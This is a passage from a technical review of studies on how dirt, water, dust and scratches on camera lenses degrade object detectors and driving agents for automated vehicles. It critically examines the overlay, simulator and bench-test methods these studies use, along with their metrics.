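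The detector and the agent also use the image differently. A detector can recognise a car from the parts that remain visible on either side of a scratch. The agent has to place its path on the road surface, where a false edge might pass for a kerb or a lane marking. The earlier example of the bus behind a water drop, also from *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), shows the same difference. However, the agent performed well with a black vertical line drawn through the centre of the image, so the scratched lens must have caused the collisions by disturbing more of the picture than a single line does.

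Feedback makes small errors worse. A car travelling at 36 km/h with a heading error of 2 degrees drifts sideways by about a metre in three seconds. Its next images then show the road from a position that the agent may never have seen in training, with the scratch still in the same place. When a detector is tested on separate photographs, an error on one doesn't affect the next.

The agent's small image also has little detail to spare. A car that is 40 pixels wide in a KITTI image, which is about 1,240 pixels wide, would be only about 12 pixels wide if the same view were reduced to a width of 384 pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci found collisions even with 200 dead pixels scattered over the image, about 0.3 percent of its area, although elsewhere they describe the agent as robust to this fault.

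*On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Secci and Ceccarelli, 2020), an earlier, shorter paper on the same project, separates the runs by weather. The results depend heavily on the individual picture overlaid. One picture of ice was among the worst failures overall. Another led to only 3 collisions in 51 sunny runs, compared with 1 for clean images, but to 22 collisions in 99 runs in wet, cloudy weather and hard rain, compared with 3 for clean images.

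The weather effect may be partly an artefact of the overlay method. Real ice on a lens darkens with its surroundings because it only passes on the light that reaches it. An overlaid image of ice normally keeps the same brightness, so it can stand out more against a dark, rainy street than real ice would.

### Adjustable dirt and compressed video

A collection of pictures has no scale from light to heavy soiling, so some researchers have written programs that generate dirt from adjustable settings. Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) combined such a program with video compression in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*. Compression is needed because a car with more than ten cameras, radars and lidars can produce tens of gigabits of data per second, more than ordinary in-car networks can carry. They used H.264, a common video standard that shrinks the data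 by predicting each frame from other frames and rounding off fine detail.

On clean video, vehicle detection stayed stable even when compression shrank the data 70-fold. Adding obstructions reduced accuracy by between 7 and 90 percent. Retraining the detectors with compressed and obstructed images improved performance by up to 35 percent. Even after retraining, accuracy fell by as much as 90 percent when obstruction affected more than 80 percent of the pixels.

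The 80 percent figure refers to extreme conditions in which retraining did not restore the detector's performance. It is not a safe limit, because it does not show that detection is reliable at 50 or 60 percent. It also refers to affected pixels, and a speck narrower than the pupil can affect most of an image without hiding any of it.

Experiments that combine dirt with compression also need to keep the dirt pattern fixed from frame to frame. Real dirt stays in the same place, so H.264 can encode it with very little data. If a program draws a new pattern on every frame, the dirt takes up data that the rest of the scene needs, and the experiment would exaggerate the loss.

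Baris and colleagues used the Spatial Recall Index to show where in the image detection suffers. The index measures recall at each pixel by taking all the true boxes in the test set that cover it and calculating the share that the detector found. If 200 cars covered a pixel across the test images and the detector found 150 of them, the index there is 0.75.

The index can reveal a local failure that barely changes overall recall. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cars, of which 40 appear at the left edge of the image. The detector finds 900 in total, including 36 at the edge. A patch of mud then hides 30 of those 36. Overall recall falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, but recall at the left edge falls from 0.90 to 0.15. The index is unreliable for pixels that few objects cross, and missing a large car lowers it across the car's entire bounding box, including parts the mud didn't cover.

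### How the adjustable overlays work

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, adapted their dirt and water overlays from the public code of Baris's group and printed the formulas. They applied the overlays to nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They also published the altered images so that other groups can test their software on the same images.

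For dirt, the program divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and places patches at random positions, sizes and angles, with stronger patches in brighter areas. It then calculates

new pixel = old pixel + α × (sum of three dirt layers)

and cuts off any result below 0 or above 255, the ends of the brightness scale. The opacity setting α runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and the density of the patches also varies between the three levels of severity.

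Unlike the blending model, this formula leaves contrast unchanged until pixels reach maximum brightness. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 and the road behind has a brightness of 100. Adding 120 to both gives 180 and 220, so the difference is still 40. Adding 200 would take both above the maximum of 255, so both are set to 255 and the pedestrian disappears. On a real lens, the difference shrinks steadily as the dirt blocks more light.

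The water overlay first smears the entire image in one direction, then adds a layer of drops at 10, 20 or 30 percent opacity. Real drops leave the glass between them clear, so the overlay looks more like a wet film than separate drops. For scratches, Kumar and colleagues pasted textures from public picture collections, much as Ceccarelli and Secci had done.

They measured the visible damage with the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The table shows how much each overlay lowered the index on average.

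| Overlay | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The first two levels of water are almost the same, so equal increases in the setting do not cause equal damage. At the same opacity setting, dirt changes the image far more than water does, so "level 2" can be interpreted only if the type of overlay is known. Scratches of mixed severity lowered the index by 0.34.

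### Newer detectors that combine several cameras

Many newer systems merge the images from all their cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings and place three-dimensional boxes on it to mark objects. BEVFusion is a network of this type that can use cameras, lidar or both. For each camera pixel, it estimates the probability that the object there is at each of a range of distances, and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. It adds lidar features to the same map before detecting objects.

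In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested BEVFusion on nuScenes without retraining it. They blurred parts of the camera images, using the outlines of soiled regions from the WoodScape dataset. With cameras alone, mean average precision (mAP) fell from 35.6 to 20.9 percent, a loss of about two-fifths. The model missed or misplaced many objects, especially distant ones. These scores are not comparable with those from KITTI, because nuScenes matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, while KITTI uses box overlap.

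With clean lidar added, the same camera soiling lowered mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7 percent, mostly because lidar alone reached 64.7 percent. Clean cameras added 3.8 points to the lidar-only score and soiled cameras added 1.0, so the soiling removed nearly three-quarters of the cameras' contribution.

Cameras matter much more when the lidar is degraded. When Kumar and colleagues deleted 90 percent of the lidar points to imitate dense fog or heavy rain, lidar alone scored 34.1 percent, while lidar with clean cameras scored 50.1 percent. They did not test soiled cameras and degraded lidar together, although a wet, muddy road could cause both.

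Part of the camera loss may come from how the overlay handles edges. According to the printed formula, the program cuts out the soiled region, blurs it against a black background and adds the result to the remaining image. In a uniform grey scene with a brightness of 100, this would give a pixel just inside a straight mask edge a brightness of 50 and a pixel just outside it 150. If the software follows the formula exactly, it surrounds each patch with a strong outline that no dirty lens would produce.

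In *Occluded nuScenes*, the researchers softened the mask before applying it, which removes this jump. The softened overlay lowered structural similarity by 0.074, less than any of their other overlays. They also report that BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6 to 48.6 percent with altered data, but they do not give separate results for dirt, water and scratches. The clean score differs from the one in the other study, so the two losses are not directly comparable.

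In the same test, the intersection over union of SimpleBEV, which marks the area that vehicles occupy on the map, fell from 47.4 to 34.3 percent. For BEVCar, which marks roads and other fixed features, it fell from 70.9 to 60.1 percent. Newer designs are therefore also vulnerable to this kind of damage, but these figures do not show how much contamination caused the drops.

### Driving software tested without the road

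End-to-end driving models plan a path directly from sensor data, so the quality of that path is more informative than the loss of a single object type. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) includes a simple test of one such model, BridgeAD, with blank images. The average distance between the planned path and the one the real driver took rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.09 to 1.83 percent.

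More than 98 percent of the paths that the model planned with no visual information were still collision-free, because the test is open-loop. The software plans a path at each recorded moment, but the car never follows it, and the next image comes from the human driver's recording. A model that would drift off the road within seconds therefore starts each new plan from where the human driver was.

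Open-loop error can be a poor predictor of driving performance, as results from the same paper show. BridgeAD had an average path error of 0.71 metres on the Bench2Drive benchmark and completed 22.7 percent of its closed-loop routes in CARLA. TCP-traj had a larger error of 1.70 metres but completed 30.0 percent, though it had the advantage of learning from an expert system's internal features. If a dirty lens raised open-loop error only slightly, that would therefore be weak evidence that the car could still drive safely. A blank image is also a much simpler failure than dirt, because software can easily recognise it and stop the car.

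### Patterns designed to cause errors

Spray and wind determine where accidental dirt lands, but an attacker could design a pattern, print it on a transparent sticker and place it on the lens. The attacker would choose the position, colour and transparency of each mark to change the detector's output as much as possible while leaving most of the scene visible. Marks on a lens are out of focus, which rules out fine detail, but they stay in view in every frame and affect every object that passes behind them. *SoK* (2024) surveys the wider field of attacks on vehicle camera systems. Ceccarelli and Secci cite proof that changing a few pixels in strategic positions can make an image classifier fail, although their own agent tolerated a single dead pixel in a corner. Mud is unlikely to form such a pattern by chance, but the same coverage can do very different amounts of damage, so a limit on coverage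 cannot by itself limit the harm.

### How closely overlays match a dirty lens

Most pasted dirt has sharper edges than real dirt on a lens. In the earlier example of a small fisheye camera, a 1 mm speck hid everything within 2.3 degrees of its centre and faded out at 9 degrees. In an image with 15 pixels per degree, that fade is about 100 pixels wide. A photograph of dirt pasted onto a road image can go from opaque to clear within two or three pixels. The early layers of a detector respond strongly to edges, so the sharp outline may disturb the detector in a way that real dirt would not.

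Other simplifications, such as leaving out flare and refraction, make an overlay too mild, so an overlay experiment gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss from a real lens, even if the covered area is the same. It is best used to compare detectors under identical conditions or to find out which part of the image matters most.

Simulated water drops can be checked against real images from a pair of cameras, one with a clean lens and one with a wet lens. *Clarity Amidst Blur* (Eberhardt et al., 2025) used such stereo images to test its simulation method. The simulated images had a lower average pixel error than those from existing methods and a competitive structural similarity. This is better evidence of realism than visual inspection, which *Occluded nuScenes* used.

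However, a detector may perform differently on two images even if their pixels are similar. The softened WoodScape overlay changed structural similarity by only 0.074, but a closely related overlay with harder edges reduced BEVFusion's camera-only mAP by two-fifths. A more direct test of the simulation would be to run one detector on the real and simulated wet images and compare which objects it loses in each.

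## A simulation of rising mud coverage with six families of detectors

*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), by Csikor and Hollósi of Széchenyi István University in Hungary, compares six families of object detectors at ten levels of mud on the lens. It uses a driving simulator, which can render the same street many times and change only the mud. Most of the overlay experiments used fixed pictures of dirt or a few grades of severity, so they showed little about how detection worsens as a lens gets dirtier.

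### Six scenes and ten levels of mud

Csikor and Hollósi rendered 7,288 clean images of 1280 by 720 pixels in aiSim, aiMotive's simulator for testing driver assistance and self-driving software. Four of the six scenes have about 700 to 800 images each: a shop car park, a suburban roundabout, a downtown street and a main road in heavy snow. The other two show the same hilly residential area, with 2,500 images in dry weather and 1,900 in rain. They then produced ten muddy versions of every scene, about 72,880 images in all, so each muddy image has a matching clean one. The scores cover only the detection of pedestrians and vehicles.

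The residential area supplies 60 percent of the images, so any average over all the images depends heavily on one neighbourhood. Snow or rain falls in 36 percent of the images. The clean versions show the same weather, so it can't by itself explain the difference between clean and muddy scores, but the view in those scenes was already poor without mud.

aiSim scatters the mud at random in irregular patches. Some are thin smears that mainly lower contrast, while others are opaque and hide the scene. Csikor and Hollósi did not know exactly how the simulator generates the mud, so they measured it from the finished images.

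### Measuring mud by changed pixels

Csikor and Hollósi first converted each clean image and its muddy twin to greyscale, with the usual weights for the three colours:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

They then compared the two images pixel by pixel. A pixel counts as dirty (D = 1) if its grey value differs between the two by more than a threshold τ, and as clean (D = 0) otherwise. The coverage measure, which they call dirtiness, is the share of dirty pixels:

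dirtiness = (number of pixels with D = 1) / (number of all pixels)

Four sample frames have a dirtiness of 0.35, 4.48, 11.2 and 16.19 percent. These levels are light to moderate compared with the 80 percent of affected pixels at which Baris and colleagues found severe losses even after retraining.

Dirtiness depends on the scene as well as the mud. Under the blending model, mud that intercepts a share *a* of the light changes a pixel by *a* times the difference in brightness between mud and scene. Suppose the mud has a grey value of 93, *a* is 0.5 and τ is 20. In front of a bright sky with a value of 200, the pixel changes by about 54 and counts as dirty. In front of asphalt with a value of 95, it changes by 1 and counts as clean, although the mud blocks the same share of the light. The same splash could therefore get a higher dirtiness value on the snowy road than on the wet residential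 street. The choice of τ also determines how many thin smears count as dirty, and Csikor and Hollósi do not give its value.

### Six families of detectors

YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12 are general-purpose detectors from the YOLO family. YOLO12 relies more than the other two on attention, a calculation that gives some parts of the image more weight. YOLO-World accepts object names as text, so it can look for classes outside a fixed list. The structure of YOLO-NAS came from an automated search through many possible designs. RT-DETR is a transformer, a type of network built around attention, and produces its final boxes without the usual step of removing duplicates.

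Each family comes in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a network learns during training. Small versions suit the limited computers in cars because they need less memory and run faster. For instance, the smallest YOLO12 takes 1.64 milliseconds per image on a T4 graphics processor.

All the detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Csikor and Hollósi did not train them further on simulated or muddy images. This keeps the comparison simple, but it means that the computer graphics, as well as the mud, could affect detection. Even without mud, a car that looks slightly unreal may have an object score close to the confidence threshold.

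### The Robustness Index

To compare detectors, Csikor and Hollósi combined four scores (F1, mAP50, mAP50–95 and recall) into a Robustness Index, or RI. It equals one minus the average relative loss:

RI = 1 − ¼ × Σ [(clean score − muddy score) / clean score]

The sum runs over the four scores. An RI of 1 means no average loss, and RI can exceed 1 if some scores improve in mud. The following example uses invented numbers.

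| Score | Clean | Muddy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 10.0% |
| mAP50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 16.0% |
| mAP50–95 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 20.0% |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.48 | 12.7% |

The average loss is 14.7 percent, so the RI is about 0.85. In the example the detector finds 48 percent of the objects, so the RI does not measure the share of objects it finds.

A relative index can also rank a poor detector above a much better one. Suppose mud lowers one detector's recall from 0.30 to 0.27 and another's from 0.80 to 0.68. The first loses 10 percent of its recall and the second 15 percent, so the first appears more robust. Yet it misses 73 of every 100 objects in mud, while the second misses 32.

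The four scores are not independent either. Recall is part of F1, and mAP50 is one of the ten values averaged to give mAP50–95. A single missed pedestrian can lower all four, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scores would be.

### Small models lost the most

Mud reduced the performance of all six families. The smallest versions lost the most on all four scores, and the smallest YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12 models had the lowest RI values. Mid-sized versions were nearly as robust as the largest ones. Csikor and Hollósi present the RI results as graphs without printed values, so the order of the detectors is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

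The formula could produce part of this pattern by itself. Small models start with lower clean scores, so the same absolute loss is a larger share of their score. A fall of 0.05 is 17 percent of 0.30 but only 8 percent of 0.60. However, Csikor and Hollósi also plotted the absolute losses, which were also largest for the smallest models, so the finding doesn't depend on dividing by the clean score.

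Low object scores may be part of the cause, since a small model's scores may be closer to the confidence threshold. They cannot be the whole cause, because the small models also lost the most mAP, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Mud must also have made these models miss more objects altogether, rank false boxes above true ones or draw looser boxes. The study does not count these errors separately, but Csikor and Hollósi recommend doing so in future work.

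A manufacturer that chose a detector by its score on clean photographs could easily pick one that performs poorly when the lens is muddy. Testing a small and a mid-sized version on the same muddy images would show how their performance differs before the manufacturer chose the car's computer.

### Differences between the families

YOLO11 had the highest average RI at nearly every level of mud. YOLO-NAS was robust even at moderate sizes, and RT-DETR was robust in all its versions but needed many more parameters. YOLO-World gained less from extra size than the other families, and its largest version lost more recall than its smaller ones. Csikor and Hollósi suggest that YOLO-World's ability to search for objects by name makes it more vulnerable, but they did not test the same network with and without that ability.

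YOLO11 leads on average, which is odd because its smallest version was among the least robust models in the study, while YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR had no such weak version. The larger YOLO11 models may have been robust enough to make up for it. The result could also depend on how Csikor and Hollósi averaged over model sizes, scenes and levels of mud.

The ranking also depends on the score used. On clean images, large RT-DETR models were among the best for recall, but the family had the lowest F1, which means that it drew many false boxes at the chosen confidence threshold. A higher threshold would remove some of them and could change the family's rank.

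An earlier study from the same research centre, *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025), compared YOLOv8 through YOLOv12 on 558 real photographs from a drive around the university campus, with mud, water drops and sun glare drawn over them. YOLOv10 had the best precision and F1 overall, while YOLOv12 had slightly better recall in several of the harder tests, particularly those with mud and glare. The 2026 comparison leaves out YOLOv10, so it doesn't establish that YOLO11 is the most robust member of the YOLO family.

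The two studies also measure performance differently. The earlier one ranked detectors by their scores on the altered images rather than by how much their scores had dropped, and it required an IoU of at least 0.8, which favours tight boxes. Its five levels of mud are also hard to interpret, because the researchers varied *p*, a parameter in the image library Albumentations that normally controls the chance that an image receives the effect. Raising *p* may have put mud on more of the images without making any one of them muddier.

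### The dip near 12 percent

The RI fell as mud increased, but not smoothly. Csikor and Hollósi's graph has a marked dip at about 12 percent dirtiness in several families. They suspected that the position of the mud was responsible and devised a Center Concentration Index, or CCI, to measure it. The index gives each pixel a weight that shrinks with distance from the centre of the image:

w(x, y) = exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

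Here (x₀, y₀) is the centre and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at twice that distance. The CCI is the share of the total weight that lies on dirty pixels:

CCI = Σ (D × w) / Σ w

If mud covered 12 percent of the image evenly, the CCI would be 0.12. The same amount of mud would give a higher value if it were concentrated in the middle and a lower value if it were around the edges.

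On the published graph, the CCI peaks at about 12 percent dirtiness and is lower near 10 and 14 percent. Csikor and Hollósi concluded that mud in the centre of the image caused the dip. This is plausible because distant vehicles and pedestrians on a straight road appear small and close to the centre of a forward camera's image, where one patch can hide several of them. A patch near the top edge mostly covers sky or buildings.

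The evidence for it is weak, though, because the mud's position wasn't controlled. The simulator placed the mud at random, and it happened to lie nearer the centre at the level where the scores dipped. The scores of several families dipped together, but they all processed the same images, so an unusually difficult set of images would have affected them all. Dirtiness also differed between scenes at the same step of the mud scale, so the images near 12 percent may have included more from a difficult scene, which could have contributed to the dip.

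A controlled test would place one mud pattern at the centre of a set of images and then move it to the edge, keeping the covered area the same. Repeating this with many patterns would separate the effect of position from chance. Researchers could also record how much of each ground-truth bounding box the mud covers, or use the Spatial Recall Index to check whether detectors miss objects where the mud is.

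Another problem is that the sample frame with a dirtiness of 0.35 percent has a published CCI of 0.22, so about 3,200 dirty pixels account for 22 percent of the image's total weight. Even if they all formed a disc at the exact centre of the image, σ would have to be 45 pixels or less. Nearly all the weight would then lie within a circle covering about 4 percent of the image, and mud anywhere else would barely affect the index.

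Csikor and Hollósi may instead have divided by the number of dirty pixels, which would make the index an average weight per dirty pixel. The sample values would then be reasonable with a much larger σ. This affects what the peak means, because the CCI in the printed formula rises whenever mud is added near the centre, even if more is added at the edges, while an average per dirty pixel would measure only the mud's position.

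The 12 percent figure is not a safety limit. Csikor and Hollósi set no failure threshold, such as a minimum recall for pedestrians at a given distance, so their results don't show how much mud is tolerable. They also combined pedestrians and vehicles in their reported scores, although mud might affect detection of the two very differently.

### Rendered drops and the loss for pedestrians

An older study of water drops did report the two classes separately. Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification*, started with 450 stereo scenes from KITTI. They calculated the distance of every pixel and turned each scene into a cloud of coloured points. They then placed drops, each shaped like part of a sphere, on a virtual windscreen.

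For every pixel behind a drop, the program traced a ray from the camera through the water, bending it at each surface, and out into the scene. The pixel took the colour of the point closest to that ray. The program then blurred the drops to make them look out of focus. Unlike a pasted picture, this method reproduces refraction, but it can't show the surroundings outside the cameras' view that a real drop would show.

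The drops reduced the detector's AP from 85.8 to 84.9 percent for cars, a relative loss of about 1 percent, and from 55.2 to 51.2 percent for pedestrians, a relative loss of about 7 percent. Overall mAP fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 4 points for pedestrians. Von Bernuth and colleagues required 70 percent overlap for both classes, while KITTI normally requires 50 percent for pedestrians. The detector may therefore have found some of the pedestrians counted as missed but drawn their boxes too loosely.

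The number of raindrops may matter more than their size. Luo, Xu and colleagues pasted drops onto real road images in *Impact of Raindrops on Camera-Based Detection in Software-Defined Vehicles* and found that density had a larger effect than diameter. However, they varied density with one type of drop and diameter with another.

### Matching a simulation to a real lens

Csikor and Hollósi did not compare aiSim's mud with photographs through a muddy lens, and they describe their results as mainly a way to compare detectors under identical conditions. They propose recording on real roads to calibrate the dirtiness measure. Studies of water drops have tried two ways of comparing simulated drops with real ones.

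One way to test a simulation is to run the same detectors on real and simulated drops. In *Dynamic Adherent Raindrop Simulator for Automotive Vision Systems*, Hamzeh, El-Shair and colleagues (2021) added simulated drops to clear images from real drives and found that detectors performed similarly on these images and on images with real rain.

The other is to measure the real loss first, then adjust the simulation until it produces the same loss. Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (*Worsening Perception*, 2021) did this for a self-driving racing car that follows a track marked with cones. They sprayed water onto the camera lens, drove laps and labelled the cones by hand. Five people then graded the drops by eye. The car's detector was YOLOv3-tiny, a small and now dated network trained on real photographs of cones.

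| Drops on the real lens | Images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 0.793 |
| Very light | 766 | 0.796 |
| Light | 764 | 0.763 |
| Moderate | 372 | 0.730 |
| Heavy | 188 | 0.587 |

Very light drops made almost no difference, and the largest change came between moderate and heavy drops. But the grades have no coverage figures, and each group of images comes from different laps, so the table doesn't give a threshold that would apply to another camera.

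Fursa and colleagues also built a copy of the track in Gazebo, an open-source robotics simulator. They drew semi-transparent circles over the simulated images and varied the opacity until mAP matched its value for each grade of real drops. They wanted to test the car's mapping and steering software with detections of the same quality as it would receive on a wet day, and did not try to make the circles look realistic.

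Their results also help to interpret the aiSim study, because both used detectors trained on real photographs. Without any drops, mAP was 0.715 in the simulator and 0.793 on the real track. As they made the drops more opaque, both scores fell but stayed roughly 8 points apart. The unfamiliar graphics lowered the starting score but barely changed how many points the detector lost as opacity rose.

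A relative index would still make the detector look less robust in the simulator. Heavy drops reduced its mAP by 0.206 on the real track, which is 26 percent of the clean score. The same absolute loss would be 29 percent of the lower clean score in the simulator. If mud behaves the same way, the RI values from aiSim somewhat exaggerate the relative loss on real images, but results from one small detector and a set of cones are limited evidence for correcting them.

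Matching the overall mAP does not ensure that the detector misses the same objects. Fursa and colleagues placed their circles at random, so the circles could hide a different cone in each frame. Mapping software can recover from that more easily than from a real drop that stays in place.

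## Bench tests of a driving camera with dust drawn on the screen

In the overlay and simulator experiments, the soiled image went straight from a computer to the detector. A bench test places a real camera in front of a screen, so the image also passes through the camera's lens, sensor and processing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how closely tests of automated driving match real driving, counts 91 studies that used no hardware or did not specify any, and 48 that used real cameras.

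In *Evaluation of Camera Recognition Performance under Blockage Using Virtual Test Drive Toolchain*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a bench test to propose cleaning the lens once dust coverage exceeds 10 percent. Their camera and recognition software came from Autonomous a2z, a South Korean developer of automated driving. The software had not been trained on blocked images, and the results describe one system as it was in 2023.

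### A camera in a dark box

The rig is a dark box about the size of a garden shed, with a 65-inch screen inside. The screen has 3840 by 2160 pixels, twice the camera's resolution in each direction. An adjustable mount positions the camera to within 0.1 mm, because recognition is very sensitive to the camera's position and angle. Son and colleagues placed the camera where it would be in the real car, at the top centre of the windscreen.

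The scenes contained 15 objects: six pedestrians (one of them a child), four vehicles, two motorcycles, a bicycle, an animal and a traffic signal. Each had a light and a dark version. The researchers drew dust over these scenes in three colours to match Korean roads: black for dust from exhaust, asphalt and tyres, yellow for the "yellow dust" that blows in from deserts, and grey for cement and stone powder. Coverage, the share of the image's pixels that the dust occupied, rose from 5 to 70 percent in steps of 5, with the same pattern across the whole view.

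Son and colleagues tested three colours of dust at 14 levels each, plus a clean screen, for a total of 43 conditions. With 15 objects in two versions each, this gave 1,290 combinations. For each combination, they recorded the object score, which runs from 0 to 100, 60 times, for 77,400 readings in all. The scenes did not move, so the 60 readings show how steady the camera's output was, not how it varied across different traffic situations.

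### What the importance figures mean

To find out which factors mattered most, Son and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict the object score. Each tree splits the readings into groups, for example those above and below 20 percent coverage, using the splits that most reduce the variation in score within groups. A factor's importance is the total reduction from its splits, averaged over the trees and scaled so that the importances of all the factors add up to 1. Coverage was the most important factor at 0.602, followed by object type at 0.179, dust colour at 0.152 and object colour at 0.067.

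An invented example with four readings shows how the calculation works.

| Dust | Score at 5% coverage | Score at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 | 10 |
| Yellow | 70 | 0 |

The mean is 40 and the variance is 1,250. Splitting the readings by coverage reduces the variance by 1,225, to 25 in each group. Splitting each group by colour then removes the remaining 25, so coverage gets an importance of 0.98 and colour 0.02. If the test had included only the 5 percent column, colour would have had an importance of 1.

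The figures therefore depend on the range of coverage tested. Son and colleagues went up to 70 percent, but dust colour made a visible difference only up to about 25 percent. Testing over such a wide range makes coverage look more important. On a lightly soiled lens, where the decision about cleaning has to be made, the importance of colour and object type may be much higher than 0.152 and 0.179. This importance measure also tends to be higher for factors with many levels, because they offer more places to split. Coverage had 14 levels, while object colour had two.

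The measure also doesn't show the direction of an effect, such as whether black dust is better or worse than yellow, and it can't show at what coverage the score drops sharply. It reduces each factor to one number, although the effect of dust colour depended heavily on the object.

### Dust colour and object colour

Son and colleagues compared the dust colours at 5 percent coverage, the lowest level tested. They first applied a Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses numbers to bring their distribution closer to a bell curve, so the averages below are not on the original scale.

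| Dust | Light objects | Dark objects | Readings analysed, out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50.7 | 47.4 | 1,721 |
| Yellow | 44.0 | 37.5 | 1,278 |
| Grey | 46.7 | 30.2 | 1,173 |

Black dust did the least harm on average. Son and colleagues suggest that this is because the software had learned from night images, which resemble a view through black dust. Dark objects behind grey dust had the lowest scores, and the researchers attribute the low scores of dark objects under grey and yellow dust to the contrast between the pale dust and the object. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Light objects scored higher than dark ones under every colour of dust, but some of that gap may have been there on the clean screen, because the averages do not subtract the clean-screen scores.

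The last column is a bigger problem. The design should have produced 5,400 readings at this coverage, but the analysis includes only 4,172, and Son and colleagues do not explain the difference. About 4 percent of the readings are missing for black dust, 29 percent for yellow and 35 percent for grey. The Box–Cox transformation normally requires numbers above zero, so the researchers may have had to drop readings in which the camera did not recognise the object at all. If so, the averages for yellow and grey dust are too high, and the camera missed about a third of the objects behind grey dust at half the proposed cleaning limit.

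Most of the differences between the six groups were statistically significant, but grey dust with light objects did not differ significantly from black dust with dark objects or from yellow dust with light objects. The statistical tests treated thousands of readings as independent, although they were repeats of only 90 combinations of object, object colour and dust colour. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

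### Where recognition failed

The table gives the coverage at which Son and colleagues report that recognition failed. They do not state what score they counted as a failure, and the steps of 5 percent limit the precision of these values.

| Object | Black dust | Yellow dust | Grey dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 15–20% | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | No failure reported; score stayed near 40 after a sharp drop at 20% | 15–20% | 15–20% |
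| Pedestrians | 20% | No failure reported; score fell slowly from about 70 to 20 | No failure reported; score fell slowly from about 70 to 20 |
| Animal | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Traffic signal | No failure reported | Almost at once, from 5% | Almost at once, from 5% |

The traffic signal had the highest scores of any object type under black dust and the lowest under yellow and grey. The order of the other types also nearly reversed. Black was the least harmful colour on average, yet pedestrians did worst under it, with a sharp fall between 10 and 15 percent coverage. A test with only one colour of dust could therefore give a misleading ranking of object types.

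To compare object types fairly, Son and colleagues kept only the 12 of the 30 object versions that scored high on the clean screen, between 85 and 93. These included only two of the six pedestrians, and not the child. In a separate grouping by score, three pedestrians, including the child, scored low in both light and dark versions, and two more scored low in their dark versions. A pedestrian who scores low on the clean screen could go undetected at much lower dust coverage than the table shows.

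The objects also differed in size and position as well as type, and there was only one animal and one traffic signal. Size affected the pedestrians' scores, and one pedestrian scored poorly because a vehicle and a traffic signal stood in the background. The early failure of the signal is a serious concern about this software, but only one signal was tested. Testing several signals of different sizes, against sky and against buildings, would show whether the problem is general.

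### How the 10 percent limit was chosen

Son and colleagues supposed that a manufacturer might require an object score of at least 40 at 10 percent coverage. Eleven of the 15 objects met that requirement. The researchers concluded that the software needed more training on the other four, and that 10 percent coverage could be the threshold for cleaning the lens.

By the study's criterion, more than a quarter of the objects had already failed at the proposed limit of 10 percent coverage. The traffic signal failed from 5 percent under yellow and grey dust, two of the three colours tested, so a car that waited for 10 percent before responding could drive for some time while unable to recognise a red light. For this system, a limit based on the most vulnerable safety-critical object would have to be below 5 percent, and finding it would require smaller steps in coverage than the experiment used.

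Son and colleagues also chose the target score of 40 without deriving it from the number of missed objects or the distance a car needs to stop. The software's confidence threshold determines whether a car would act on an object that scores 40. The study reports neither recall nor false detections, so the target can't be converted into an error rate.

Tests with still scenes do not measure when the camera detects an object. A pedestrian who is too small to recognise at 60 metres may be easy to recognise at 30, so dust might delay detection without preventing it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second delay. The bench could show moving traffic and measure that delay, but the published test used fixed positions.

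There is also no reason to expect another camera to have the same limit. In the mud simulation, results differed greatly between small and mid-sized detectors trained on the same photographs, and retraining could have changed Autonomous a2z's software considerably. Son and colleagues call for tests of cameras from other manufacturers. Their method of comparing systems on the same scenes is easier to defend than the 10 percent figure.

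### Dust on a screen and dust on glass

Dust drawn on a screen is at the same distance as the scene, so both are equally sharp in the camera's image. Each drawn speck has a clear edge and completely hides whatever is behind it, whereas real dust on the glass is far out of focus. Son and colleagues based their specks on grains 75 micrometres wide and accounted for the distance between lens and screen, but a flat picture can't reproduce the defocus.

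Fine dust on a lens affects the picture very differently from dust drawn on the screen. With a lens opening 3 mm wide, a 75-micrometre grain blocks at most 1/1,600 of the light from any distant point. An even layer over 10 percent of the glass would therefore dim the picture only slightly, while the same coverage on the screen hides a tenth of the picture. The bench test probably exaggerates the harm from thin, even dust in soft daylight.

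Other differences could make the test too mild. The screen is the only light source in the dark box, and it can't show a lamp as bright as a real one, so the test leaves out most scattered light. The drawn dust also keeps a fixed brightness, like the pasted ice in the overlay tests. The brightness of real dust changes with the light, so the ranking of dust colours might change with the time of day.

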